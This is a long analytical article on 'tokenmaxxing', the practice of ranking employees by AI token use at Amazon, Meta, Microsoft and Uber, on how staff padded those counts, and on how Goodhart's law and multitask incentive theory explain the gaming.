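Amazon told its staff that token statistics would not count in evaluations. But Meta's head of personnel, Janelle Gale, had announced that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January the company introduced bonuses of up to 200 percent or more for its highest performers, according to Munis. Employees can earn a title like "Token Legend" and show it to a manager much more easily than they can demonstrate impact. Employees at both companies padded their token counts, so Amazon's assurance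 evidently did not prevent it.

### The case for using more tokens

Bosworth had been one of the best-known advocates of heavy AI use. He said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. "It's like, this is easy money," he told Forbes, according to Roytburg. "Keep doing it. No limit." Exame dates his similar remarks to February, before the ranking became public.

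The spending makes financial sense if the productivity figure is right. If the engineer earns $500,000 a year and uses $500,000 worth of tokens, Meta pays twice as much for five to ten times the work, so each piece of work costs 20 to 40 percent of what it did before. Meta would break even if the engineer became twice as productive.

But Bosworth was describing his best engineer, and he did not explain in the published remarks how he measured the gain. By the same reasoning, the leading Claudeonomics user's spending is much harder to defend. That user's tokens would have cost more than $1.4 million in a month at Munis's rate. Someone on $500,000 a year earns about $42,000 a month, and would have to do nearly 35 times as much work to justify that bill.

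Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in what he called a thought experiment that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*, he compared an engineer who did without tokens to a chip designer who chose paper and pencil over design software. He also imagined giving engineers tokens worth about half their base pay so they could be "amplified 10 times".

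The comparison works well for someone who uses almost no AI, since a chip designer who never opens the design software probably does have a problem. It is less useful for deciding where to set the minimum, and it doesn't show whether a designer who uses the software constantly is better than one who uses it less. Huang's $250,000 a year is about $21,000 a month, while many Microsoft engineers were using hundreds to a few thousand dollars' worth, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*.

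Bosworth and Huang defended large token bills, which a company can pay without ranking anyone. Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, came closer to defending the contest. "We all should be tokenmaxxing," she told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*. She thinks AI will fundamentally change how people work, so a company most needs its employees to become enthusiasts. Her own firm had a ranking, according to Quartz. May Habib, whose company, Writer, also ranks its staff, concedes that there is some waste.

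Waste can be worth paying for if it comes from experiments. Bergmann describes tokenmaxxing as a way of getting a company's staff to discover its most valuable uses of AI. If a hundred employees each spend $1,000 on tokens and 99 learn nothing, but the last finds a method that saves 1,000 colleagues an hour a week, the company recovers the $100,000 in a week, assuming an hour of their time costs $100. Managers can't know in advance which experiment will succeed, so it may be sensible to encourage all of them and tolerate the failures.

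This is a good argument for experimenting, but a token ranking counts an experiment the same as an agent repeating pointless steps, which teaches nobody anything. The argument also assumes that people share what they find, and the hidden prompts Conaway mentions suggest that competitors may not.

Flat fees probably made tokenmaxxing look more sensible than it was, because unused tokens are lost and extra ones cost the customer nothing. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI developer, said he felt nervous when he had part of a subscription left over, according to Bergmann. But when customers pay by the token, every pointless task adds to the bill. Anthropic moved from a flat fee to charging by use, according to Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, and the coding tool GitHub Copilot did the same on June 1. One Copilot user's bill rose from about $50 to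 $3,000, Quartz reports.

Several of these advocates also profit from AI use. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, Writer sells AI to businesses, and Sequoia has stakes in companies including Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. Bergmann, whose employer, IBM, also sells AI, points out Nvidia's and Sequoia's interests but allows that the speakers may believe what they say. Bosworth's position is different, since Meta was paying for much of its employees' AI, and by June the company had given up on the idea of "no limit". The Information reported that month that Meta planned to limit employees' token use as its costs reached billions of dollars. Meta expected to introduce formal budgets in 2027.

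### A ranking that seems to have worked

The best evidence for rankings comes from Shopify, which makes software for online shops and built a token leaderboard in 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer reports no earlier one. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, said the company celebrated its heaviest users but also wanted to know what they were doing. If someone spent $1,000 a month on a coding tool, he asked why, so an employee running agents on pointless tasks would have had to explain them.

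Shopify also cuts off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day, though the employee can restore it if the jump was deliberate. Thawar said the cutoff had caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's own systems. He found it more useful to look at each employee's cost per token than at their total, because expensive tokens tended to come from people doing in-depth work.

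Nothing in the reporting suggests that KiroRank or Claudeonomics had checks like these. But Shopify's account comes from the executive in charge, and even he came to dislike the competition. The company renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop trying to reach the top.

### Uber looks for the benefit

Uber encouraged its engineers to use AI coding tools, particularly Claude Code, and ranked teams by their total use. According to Angelo, the company spent its 2026 budget for these tools in four months, about three times as fast as planned. In May, Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he could not yet connect the rising use with more useful features for customers.

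McLaughlin's *Uber COO Says AI Lacks ROI* reports the remarks under a headline that goes further than Macdonald did. Macdonald conceded that Uber might be releasing more, but he had difficulty getting from a usage statistic to a claim like "25% more useful consumer features". There could be a gain that he couldn't see, especially in work that customers never notice. Still, Uber pays for these tools and had every reason to look for a return, so its failure to find one is stronger evidence than a supplier's confidence that the return exists.

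A study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, found that AI agents increased the amount of code written by 741 percent but the number of software releases by only 20 percent, according to Quartz. That is about seven times as much code for each release. The increase in releases is a real improvement, but far smaller than anyone judging the tools by code volume would have expected.

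By August Uber was more optimistic. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, announced that "the so-called tokenmaxxing era" was ending (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). Four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools, and each token cost less, partly because of better caching and a different default model. Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. If the new users each consumed as many tokens as the old ones, the price per token would have to fall by 75 percent to keep the bill level. His post also does not answer Macdonald's question, since lower token prices don't show whether AI use is producing useful features.

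Some companies reward results instead. Axon offers cash bonuses tied to productivity, and Box has made its product plans more ambitious, Shopifreaks reports. Many people who work with token counts seem to want something similar. In a LeadDev survey, 58 percent said their organization measured AI's impact by token use, and 57 percent called this an ineffective way to judge its value. But a company can only reward results it can measure, and Macdonald's problem was that Uber could not yet measure them.

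Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, doubt that Uber and Meta are typical. After talking to more than 50 business customers, they concluded that the press had overstated the two companies' retreat and that the companies' problems came from poor incentives, which the researchers did not find elsewhere. If they are right, the problems reflect more on the rankings than on AI coding tools.

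### Microsoft's budgets

Microsoft had run a token leaderboard since January, and some of its most senior engineers, who had previously written little code, reached the top five. In July the company gave every division a token budget and made a cheaper model the default. "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for," executive vice-president Jay Parikh told staff in an email that 404 Media first reported.

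Under a budget, a pointless task uses up tokens that colleagues may need, so a manager has a reason to object to it. But Microsoft's employees can still see their individual use on a dashboard, and a new engineer who fears looking idle may keep padding their usage until the division runs short of tokens. Budgets also lead to a different kind of gaming. Huang and colleagues found employees exploiting their Microsoft 365 Copilot subscriptions to make their token allowances last longer.

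## The measures Amazon adopted afterwards

Amazon tried to judge AI by the software its engineers released, but it also kept counting tokens and defended doing so in its October memo. It set no limit on tokens, whereas Microsoft limited what each division could spend on AI.

### Normalized deployments

When KiroRank closed in May, the press reported that Amazon was tracking "normalized deployments" (a deployment puts new code live) instead of raw token totals, but outlets described the measure differently. According to Tilo, it tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, which sounds like a count of people. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* describes it as tracking useful AI-generated code, while the Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, describes it as tracking AI-assisted code that ships. These last two descriptions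 also differ, since code that ships isn't always useful.

Amazon's researchers had already used the term and explained it more fully. Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* defines "cost to serve software" as the money spent on software divided by the number of units that reach customers. Most Amazon teams run small, separate services, so their unit is a deployment. Teams that work on one large program can count approved code changes instead. The researchers model the cost using developer time, its largest component.

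If a team of eight engineers makes 16 deployments a week, or two per engineer, each deployment takes half a week of one engineer's time. If the team reaches 20 deployments a week, each takes 0.4 of a week, and the labor cost per deployment falls by a fifth.

A deployment counts in this calculation whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The researchers treat AI as one possible reason for a team's speed, but the press described it as part of the measure. Amazon may have used one name for two measures, or the newspapers may have simplified.

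"Normalized" presumably means adjusted so that different teams can be compared, but Amazon has described several adjustments. The research article uses "normalized deployments per builder week" (a builder is anyone who makes software), so the adjustment may be at least partly for team size. In Amazon's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, AWS vice-president Swami Sivasubramanian defines "normalized deployment velocity" as the number of features a team deploys per sprint (a short, fixed period of work) relative to its past rate. By that definition, a team that goes from two features per sprint to four gets the same score as one that goes from five to ten.

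The measure also predates the trouble in May. Bethany Otto, who works on Amazon's internal developer tools, described "normalized production deployments" in a talk at the company's re:Invent conference in December 2025 (transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Drecksler reported that the retail division was tracking weekly deployments per engineer by April. The Miami Herald's statement that the measure replaced KiroRank is therefore misleading, though Amazon may have started using it to evaluate AI tools only around May.

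### How engineers could game deployments

The simplest way to raise the deployment count is to split one change into several. If the team of eight releases each of its changes in two halves, it makes 32 deployments a week instead of 16. Its reported cost per deployment halves, but customers get the same software. Comparing the team with its own past doesn't expose the trick, because the past figures come from larger releases. A manager may also struggle to object, since small releases are often good practice because they are easier to check and undo.

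Mistakes can also raise the number of deployments. A team that releases a faulty feature and then repairs it twice has made three deployments, instead of the one it would have made had the feature worked. Amazon Science found that teams whose engineers received more urgent alerts had a lower cost per deployment, because an alert can lead the team to deploy a fix. The researchers doubted that this kind of work was the most useful to customers.

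Otto's group watches for this with what she called "tension metrics", such as the number of high-severity problem reports in the same period. These metrics would probably reveal a team that keeps breaking things, but not one that splits up harmless changes.

She also raised Goodhart's law, and answered that Amazon compares each team only with its own past and that teams concentrate on things they can control. The comparison removes the pleasure of beating a neighboring team, but one of the controllable things she listed was whether teams deploy often, which is nearly the same as the measure itself.

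Still, deployments are harder to inflate than token use. An employee can run a pointless agent overnight without anyone's approval, but a code change normally has to pass review and work when it goes live. Deployments are also measured by team, so a single engineer would gain less from padding the figure. Amazon Science says that looking at teams prevents managers from using code review speed to judge individual engineers.

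### Feature velocity and the absence of token caps

In October, Marc Brooker, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at AWS, told CNBC that Amazon looks at what he called "feature velocity". According to Business Today, this includes product launches and successful changes made in production.

The word "successful" should exclude changes that fail, but ten small changes would presumably still look better than one large one. Launches are harder to split because customers and colleagues notice them. Launches may also take many months, so a team that changes how it works in January might not launch anything until autumn.

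Brooker's answer helps explain why Amazon could do without token caps, which The Indian Express notes some other companies had introduced by then. A cap stops useful and useless agents alike once the allowance runs out. Without one, a team whose agents are doing good work can continue, but somebody has to notice when an agent's work is pointless, and Amazon gave that job largely to managers.

### What the memo told engineers

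Amazon presented the memo as an update from its senior engineers on what a developer's job is "in the age of AI", according to TechRadar's *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive*. The memo accompanied a revised description of the software engineer's job, which senior engineers had based on the habits of Amazon's most successful developers. Tilo reports that they chose not to define good AI practice because they expected any definition to look outdated within a year. The new description focuses on an engineer's effect on customers, the business and the team.

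Terk Terkowitz, the vice-president who introduced the memo, described a "Renaissance Developer" who combines AI with human judgment and expertise. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, had used the phrase at re:Invent the previous December, when he said that the renaissance developer "is actually not about AI", according to Computer Weekly. In the memo, however, Amazon wrote that it was "certain" AI would be at the center of software engineering, whatever the best practices turned out to be.

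Amazon said it preferred to measure long-term outcomes but admitted that these arrive late and are hard to trace to a cause. In some cases it had therefore relied on input metrics, such as token use and AI adoption, and on counts of code changes and reviews. "We are all aware of how deeply flawed these metrics are," the memo reads. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Terkowitz as saying, "They are disconnected from what matters." Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* softens this to a conditional claim that the metrics become flawed when they are disconnected from results.

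Amazon warned that turning these counts into targets could raise costs and make software needlessly complicated. Yet it had set a target for one of them, the share of developers who use AI each week. Tilo's article mentions that target as though it still applied in October. A developer counts toward it by sending one cheap prompt a week, so the warning about cost applies much more to token counts. But the warning would have been a good time for Amazon to say whether the target still applied.

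### Do the counts still track results?

Amazon justified keeping the counts by saying they had correlated well with the outputs that matter and that it expected this to continue for some time. Its reasons were that the teams that had embraced AI most, which it calls frontier teams, were delivering more, and that people who were not adopting AI or raising their output metrics were falling behind.

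The second reason is partly circular, because someone whose output metrics aren't rising will by definition fall behind on them. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) points out that Amazon gave no figures for the frontier teams' gains. A correlation can also weaken once employees start trying to raise the count, as some had by May.

The Amazon Science article contains better evidence. The researchers studied Amazon Q Developer, an earlier tool that completes code as an engineer types, over nine months, using this model:

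y_it = a_i + λ_t + βy_i,t−1 + γX_it + ε_it

y_it is the normalized deployments per builder for team i in week t. a_i is a constant for each team, so the speed of a team that was always fast isn't counted as an effect of the tool. λ_t covers anything that affects every team in the same week, such as a holiday. The next term carries over part of the previous week's result. X_it contains the share of the team using the tool and how often the team reversed releases or had to intervene by hand. ε_it is what the model leaves unexplained.

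The researchers describe early evidence that the tool sped up both code reviews and deployments, but do not say by how much. The model may also confuse the tool's effect with that of other changes made at the same time. For example, if a team starts using the tool in the same month that its manager cancels half its meetings, the model's estimate of the tool's effect may include time saved by having fewer meetings.

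This is reasonable support for tracking adoption, at least for that tool, but not for tracking tokens, because the study measured how many people on a team used AI, not how much text they put through it.

### Questions for the lightest and heaviest users

Amazon advised managers to look at the 10th and 90th percentiles of AI adoption, which mark off the lightest and heaviest tenths of users. Managers were to find out why the lightest users weren't using AI effectively, and check whether the heaviest were delivering more as a result.

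Osmonbekov describes this as a ranking of individuals within a team, while Tilo describes a ranking of teams. A lone skeptic would stand out in a ranking of individuals but might be hard to notice in a team's average.

The check on heavy users improves on KiroRank because an employee who automated thousands of prompts would have a very high count and no extra releases to explain it. But someone who pads just enough to leave the bottom tenth would avoid both checks. There will also always be a bottom tenth. If all 100 engineers doubled their use of AI, the same ten people would still be in it.

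Terkowitz wrote that work that doesn't benefit from current AI tools is "a finding, not a failing". He said engineers should document the reason, share it with colleagues, take it to their manager and look for solutions. He added that an engineer who can explain where AI doesn't yet help is showing the judgment Amazon wants. According to EconoTimes, Amazon also expects its technical leaders to try the tools on production work and report specific cases where they fall short.

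An engineer with a good reason to avoid AI therefore has official permission to say so, but a manager may still ask about their low usage number. Infobae's columnist found it striking that Amazon declared the metric broken and then, two paragraphs later, explained why it would keep using it. The columnist thought Amazon had discovered that measuring use produces more use rather than results.

Amazon's defenders could reply that a low figure is meant to make managers ask why usage is low, not to answer that question. EconoTimes interprets the advice as telling managers to ask about obstacles when adoption is low. Many engineers won't volunteer that a tool has failed them, so a manager who wants to hear about failures could sensibly start with the people who use it least. For example, an engineer might explain that agents keep breaking an old billing system because it has no automated tests.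 The manager could then find time to write the tests, or agree that the system is best left to people.

That works if the manager sincerely wants to know. But looking for obstacles assumes that people would use AI if nothing stood in their way, and the engineer may be right that AI doesn't help. Amazon also told staff that it was "appropriate" to use these metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers. Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether the metrics count in formal performance reviews or promotion decisions. In May, Amazon had at least told employees that token statistics would not affect their evaluations.

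In October, the month the memo became public, Amazon let go fewer than 1,000 white-collar workers, mostly from its retail unit, according to The Indian Express. None of the coverage links those cuts to AI use, but an engineer in that unit might well decide that running a few extra agents was safer than having to explain a finding.

### The 4.5-fold gain

Amazon's pilots provide the closest thing to published figures on frontier teams. Sivasubramanian describes three pilots, each with a different kind of team and a different measure.

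| Pilot | Who took part | Reported gain | What Amazon compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | Six senior engineers | About 20-fold | Commits (saved code changes) per developer, which rose from 2 to 40 a week |
| Prime Video | Six engineers, for 10 days | Nearly sixfold | 556 commits against a baseline of 96 |
| Amazon Stores | More than 50 ordinary teams | Median of 4.5-fold | Features deployed per sprint against the past |

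The first two are weak evidence about an average team. The Bedrock group included two distinguished engineers and some of Amazon's strongest specialists, according to *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026), an account of a talk by Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer who works mostly on Kiro. In 76 days, the group built a new system that Amazon had expected to take 30 people up to 18 months. But the original estimate also covered moving customers and models to the new system, so the comparison may overstate the group's speedup.

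The Prime Video engineers had no on-call duties and few meetings, and a senior colleague had spent three weeks preparing their tasks. The team attributed its AI-related gain to three factors of 1.5 each, which multiply to about 3.4. One factor was uninterrupted time for difficult work, which Amazon could have given its engineers without AI. The other two factors multiply to 2.25.

The Stores pilot is much more informative because ordinary teams did their normal work. But Amazon's representatives disagree about which teams the 4.5-fold figure describes. According to theCUBE Research's *AI Productivity Requires a New Software Development Model*, Steve Terza, a director of software development at Amazon, gave it as the median improvement in feature delivery speed "across dozens of teams". Kiro's product page *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* applies it only to teams that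 reorganized their work around AI. Liguori says that half the teams gained less than threefold and that 4.5 was the median of the better half.

If there were exactly 50 teams, Liguori's version means that 25 gained less than threefold and the middle team of the other 25 gained 4.5-fold. At most 12 of the 50 could then have gained more than 4.5-fold. With the teams ranked from smallest gain to largest, the median for all 50 is the average of the 25th and 26th gains. The 25th is below 3 and the 26th is at most 4.5, so the median must be under 3.75. That would still be a remarkable gain for ordinary teams, but it differs from the figure Amazon advertises.

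How Amazon divided the teams matters more than the exact median. Sivasubramanian describes the pilot as an experiment in which half the teams used existing approaches and half used new ones. If Amazon assigned the teams at random, the difference between the halves would be strong evidence for the new ways of working. Liguori's account reads more like an observational study, in which Amazon watched the teams for most of a year and found that those that pulled ahead had reorganized their work. In that case, the better teams may have been the ones with the time and skill to reorganize, and they might have pulled ahead without reorganizing.

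It is also unclear how the 50 teams came to take part. Sivasubramanian says there were "no handpicked engineers", but that doesn't rule out teams with unusually keen managers. In a talk published by IT Revolution, a former Amazon employee described piloting AI-native work with about 15 teams from organizations "that wanted to step in", though this may have been a different pilot. If the 50 teams also volunteered, their results would probably be better than those of teams that had to be persuaded.

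AWS's *Measuring the Impact of AI Assistants on Software Development* recommends a stricter method to customers, which is to find two similar teams, give only one of them AI assistants, and compare them over two or three release cycles. In the Stores pilot, every team seems to have had AI. Each team was compared with its own past, so the gains attributed to the new practices also include the effects of anything else that improved during the year, such as the AI models.

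The pilot poses another problem for the memo. About 90 percent of the teams used Kiro, but half gained much less than the others, so a manager could have learned little about a team's results from whether it used the tool. Token counts might have been a better guide, since the leading teams left several agents running for hours at a time. But almost every team Liguori's colleagues interviewed slowed down at first while it rewrote instructions and tests for its agents. A manager who checked the heaviest users during those weeks would have seen high usage and falling output, much as if the team had been padding its token count.

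Amazon also uses these results to sell AI. AWS's *Agentic AI that moves as fast as you do* advertises "median gains of 4.5x" right after the Bedrock story, without mentioning that the figure comes from other teams. Kiro's product page carries the line "Not projections. Measured results" and then lists the Prime Video project, whose estimate fell from 90 weeks to 24. Liguori makes clear that the 24 weeks was also a projection.

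When she spoke, Amazon hoped to extend the approach to its next 2,000 teams. Since it could hardly have converted them all at once, it could have picked the first teams at random, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the new way of working.

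## Why counting AI use invited gaming

Amazon's retail division and Bethany Otto had both cited Goodhart's law before the first report of padding, but that general warning doesn't explain why employees padded token counts in particular, or how much padding it takes to make a figure useless.

### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original observation in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Suppose a government notices that prices rise faster whenever the amount of money in bank accounts grows quickly, and limits that amount to hold down inflation. Banks and their customers then have a reason to move money into accounts the official figure leaves out,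 and the figure stops predicting inflation.

The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was exam results. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes between students.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had reached a similar conclusion as early as 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. A school that teaches to the test gets misleading scores and may also teach worse. At Amazon, padding made the token counts less informative and cost money.

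### How two engineers can reverse a correlation

In October, Amazon defended its counts by saying they correlated well with results. A correlation of 1 means two figures rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises.

Take a made-up team of five engineers:

| Engineer | Code changes shipped | Tokens before padding (millions) | Tokens after padding (millions) |
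|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| E | 10 | 50 | 50 |

At first, the correlation between tokens used and changes shipped is 1. Then A and B, who don't want to be at the bottom of the list, leave agents running overnight on pointless tasks. Everyone ships as much as before, but the team's token use doubles from 150 million to 300 million, and A and B move to the top of the list despite having shipped the least. The correlation is now −280/√(3,400 × 40), or about −0.76.

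If all five engineers each added 50 million tokens, the correlation would still be 1 and only the bill would change. Padding weakens the correlation most when the people who produce the least do most of it, and they may well have the most to fear from a low token count.

The effect of padding also depends on how many people do it. Suppose a group of 100 engineers has 20 at each of the five original levels, and only one of them pads, going from 10 million tokens to 100 million. The correlation falls only to 0.82, so Amazon's claim could be true even though some employees were gaming the counts. But one of the least productive engineers is now in first place, and among the 21 heaviest users (the padder and the 20 honest engineers at 50 million) the correlation is −1. A high correlation across the whole company is therefore poor support for a leaderboard, which draws attention to the heaviest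 users.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the general problem as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), very large ones are rare and the damage is mild. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge discrepancies are more common than huge achievements, so among the highest values of M, a higher value tends to go with a worse result.

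Token counts look more like the second case. The top user on Claudeonomics, Meta's ranking, used about 400 times as many tokens as the average employee, but is unlikely to have done 400 times as much useful work. However, one extreme user doesn't establish the shape of the whole distribution, and Amazon has not published its employees' token counts.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which often occur together. Only one of them requires anyone to game the measure.

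In the regressional case, the measure is partly noise, so choosing the people with the highest scores also selects for noise in their favor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Token counts are noisy because, according to Digital Today's *Heavy AI token use does not translate into proportionate output*, changing the AI model or its settings can change consumption a lot. Suppose useful work and noise are independent, follow bell curves and each account for half of the variance in token counts. An engineer who is 40 million tokens above average should then get credit for only about 20 million. Discounting everyone's score this way doesn't change the ranking.

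In the extremal case, people push a measure beyond the range in which it used to work. Jellyfish's *Is tokenmaxxing cost effective?* covers about 7,500 developers. Those who used the fewest tokens completed 0.77 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, and those who used the most completed 2.15. But the median developer used about 7 million tokens per pull request, while developers in the top tenth used about 69 million. At the median rate, 69 million tokens would produce almost ten pull requests instead of one. Jellyfish sells software for tracking engineers' work, and its data don't show what caused the difference, but the pattern suggests that token counts become a worse measure of output as they grow.

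Causal failure comes from mistaking a sign of success for its cause. For example, a company's fastest teams may also use the most AI because their code has good automated tests, which make it easier both to use agents and to release software. If a manager notices only the AI use and tells other teams to use more, a team without those tests could raise its token count and release nothing extra. The managers in Denny's account may have made this mistake, since they wanted AI used on every task whether or not it helped.

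In the adversarial case, the people being measured have goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding them. They write the person's new goal as the old one plus the measure:

G_new = G_old + M

The person then looks for something that raises M and that the measure's designer ignored or assumed was constant. At Amazon, that was AI activity nobody needed, which a company could reasonably ignore until agents made it easy to produce in bulk.

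The cobra effect best describes the cheating that employees admitted to 404 Media. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), senior engineers wrote that they relied on their colleagues' "strong ownership and focus on delivering results" to avoid the bad effects of these metrics. A sense of ownership may stop engineers from running pointless agents, but the other three mechanisms would remain even if every employee were honest, and token counts would still be noisy.

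### Rewarding one task among several

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In the model set out by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an employee divides effort t among several tasks. This produces a benefit B(t) for the employer at a personal cost C(t) to the employee. The employer sees only imperfect signals of the effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each signal. It chooses the rates that maximize

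B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα

given that the employee will choose whatever effort is best for themselves, αᵀμ(t) − C(t). Here μ(t) is the expected value of the signals, r is how much the employee dislikes risk and Σ describes the measurement errors. The last term in the employer's formula is the cost of exposing the employee to pay that depends partly on luck.

Holmström and Milgrom's main results concern jobs in which the employee finds an hour on one task no harder than an hour on another. If the employer pays for the first task and can't measure the second, only time on the first raises the employee's pay, so the employee moves time to it. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly argued that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the less an employer should reward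 the part it can measure. They found that a fixed wage is sometimes best, even when the employer can measure some of the work well.

Much of a software engineer's work, such as preventing failures or persuading colleagues not to build something, is hard to count. One Amazon employee complained that KiroRank made people focus on volume rather than efficiency, Mediaweek reports. The model implies that token counts should carry little or no reward, which was roughly Amazon's official policy.

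The model doesn't fit perfectly, because an agent running overnight takes almost no effort away from an employee's other work. Padding mostly wasted Amazon's money, although the employee who kept refining an automated method clearly spent some time on it. But Holmström and Milgrom also allow for employees who influence a measure through activities the employer never wanted, such as manipulating accounts, which is closer to what happened. They add that an employer can restrict such activities, as Microsoft's token budgets do, instead of paying more for the alternatives.

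IBM had made a similar mistake decades earlier. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI 많이 쓰면 일 잘할까?* (2026), IBM was judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote when it began developing the OS/2 operating system with Microsoft in 1985. When Microsoft's programmers shortened IBM's code to make it faster, IBM's managers told them to lengthen it again. The newspaper blames this for OS/2 being slow and full of bugs, but that is probably too simple an explanation for such a large project.

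Amazon knew about this problem too. AWS's *How generative AI is transforming developer workflows at Amazon* criticizes organizations for chasing "simplified metrics like lines of code". Token counts are even easier to inflate than line counts were in the 1980s, when programmers had to write the extra lines themselves.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Cost of faking | Who sees the figure | What is at stake | Distance from useful work |
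|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly target | One short prompt a week | Managers, and teams for their own rate | Officially nothing, but some managers press for it | Far: one trivial question counts |
| Individual token counts | A few minutes to set up an agent; Amazon pays for the tokens | The employee and managers | Officially nothing, but employees fear otherwise | Far: counts text, useful or not |
| KiroRank | Automated prompts or an agent | Reportedly most of the company | A rank and a badge | Far: counts activity on Kiro |
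| Claudeonomics | An agent; Meta pays for the tokens | Colleagues on Meta's intranet | A title, at a company that reviews "AI-driven impact" | Far: counts text, useful or not |
| Normalized deployments | Splitting up real changes, each of which must pass review | Amazon's developer tools group; other viewers not reported | How Amazon judges AI tools; effect on individuals not reported | Closer: code goes live, though customers may not need it |

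The weekly target measures useful work about as poorly as a token count does, and it is even easier to fake. But it produces little waste, because a second prompt in the same week adds nothing to the figure. The measures known to have attracted large amounts of pointless work had no upper limit, and the employer paid for every extra unit.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Nobody Won the Token Race* argues that real problems limit AI use, since an agent with a real task eventually finishes it, while an agent with no clear purpose can keep checking its work forever. There are exceptions, as an agent searching for a rare software fault may also run for days without a clear end. But a manager can ask what that agent is looking for, which is more useful than knowing how many tokens it has used.

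Padding did not depend on colleagues seeing the figure, as the Microsoft engineer's account shows, and neither public ranking needed to offer money.

No one has reported gaming of normalized deployments. This is weak evidence that the measure works, because reporters were looking for inflated AI use.

### Why Amazon's assurance did not prevent gaming

Amazon told employees that token statistics would not affect their evaluations. An employee could mostly believe this and still pad their count because it was so easy.

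Suppose an engineer earning $200,000 a year thinks they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing their job over a low token count, and that they would then be out of work for six months. The expected loss is $100. Setting up a scheduled agent takes perhaps ten minutes, or about $17 of their time. If the engineer doesn't expect to get caught, padding their count is worthwhile even though they are 99.9 percent sure that Amazon is telling the truth. Amazon pays for the tokens, which could cost far more than $100.

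Amazon's assurance covered only formal evaluations, but employees also care about layoffs, promotions and their manager's general opinion of them. One employee who cheated had already been criticized in a review for using AI too little.

Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) reports that Meta cut nearly 8,000 jobs in May and that 26 employees sued, alleging that the company had considered token use and AI activity when deciding whom to dismiss. They say the tracking continued during medical and parental leave, which lowered their scores. The allegations came too late to explain the padding at Amazon in the spring, but they show why an employee might not trust an assurance that covers only performance reviews.

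Amazon could have made its promise more credible by hiding individual figures from managers. The company said it tracked tokens to understand costs, and team totals would have been enough for most of that. An automatic alert like Shopify's could have caught runaway agents without showing every manager a list of names. Amazon instead hid the team-wide statistics from colleagues but left them visible to managers.

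Some employees would probably have gamed a ranking even if they had fully trusted Amazon. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in his book *The Score* that what we measure shapes our goals, according to DT Next's *Metric madness*. Someone who wants to write good software may look at a leaderboard every morning and gradually come to care about their rank for its own sake. Something similar may have happened to the employee who kept refining their automated prompts.

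Openly rewarding AI use doesn't solve the problem either. Tech Trenches reports that the language-learning company Duolingo tied evaluations to AI adoption, then reversed the policy after staff objected that it rewarded using the tools instead of getting results. Amazon's employees had no such policy to object to, because officially their evaluations were not tied to AI use.

### Can a crude measure be worth its waste?

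A company might accept some gaming if a crude measure persuaded enough people to try a useful tool. Gil Luria's point that most people won't change their habits without an incentive supports this. So does Jellyfish's finding, reported by Digital Today, that teams with high AI use completed about 77 percent more pull requests than teams with low use.

After Uber began ranking teams by AI use, the share of its engineers using AI agents for coding rose from 32 percent in February to 84 percent in March, according to Tech Trenches, which attributes the increase to the ranking. Better tools may also have contributed, and some of the new users may only have been pretending. But the increase was so large and fast that the ranking probably played some part.

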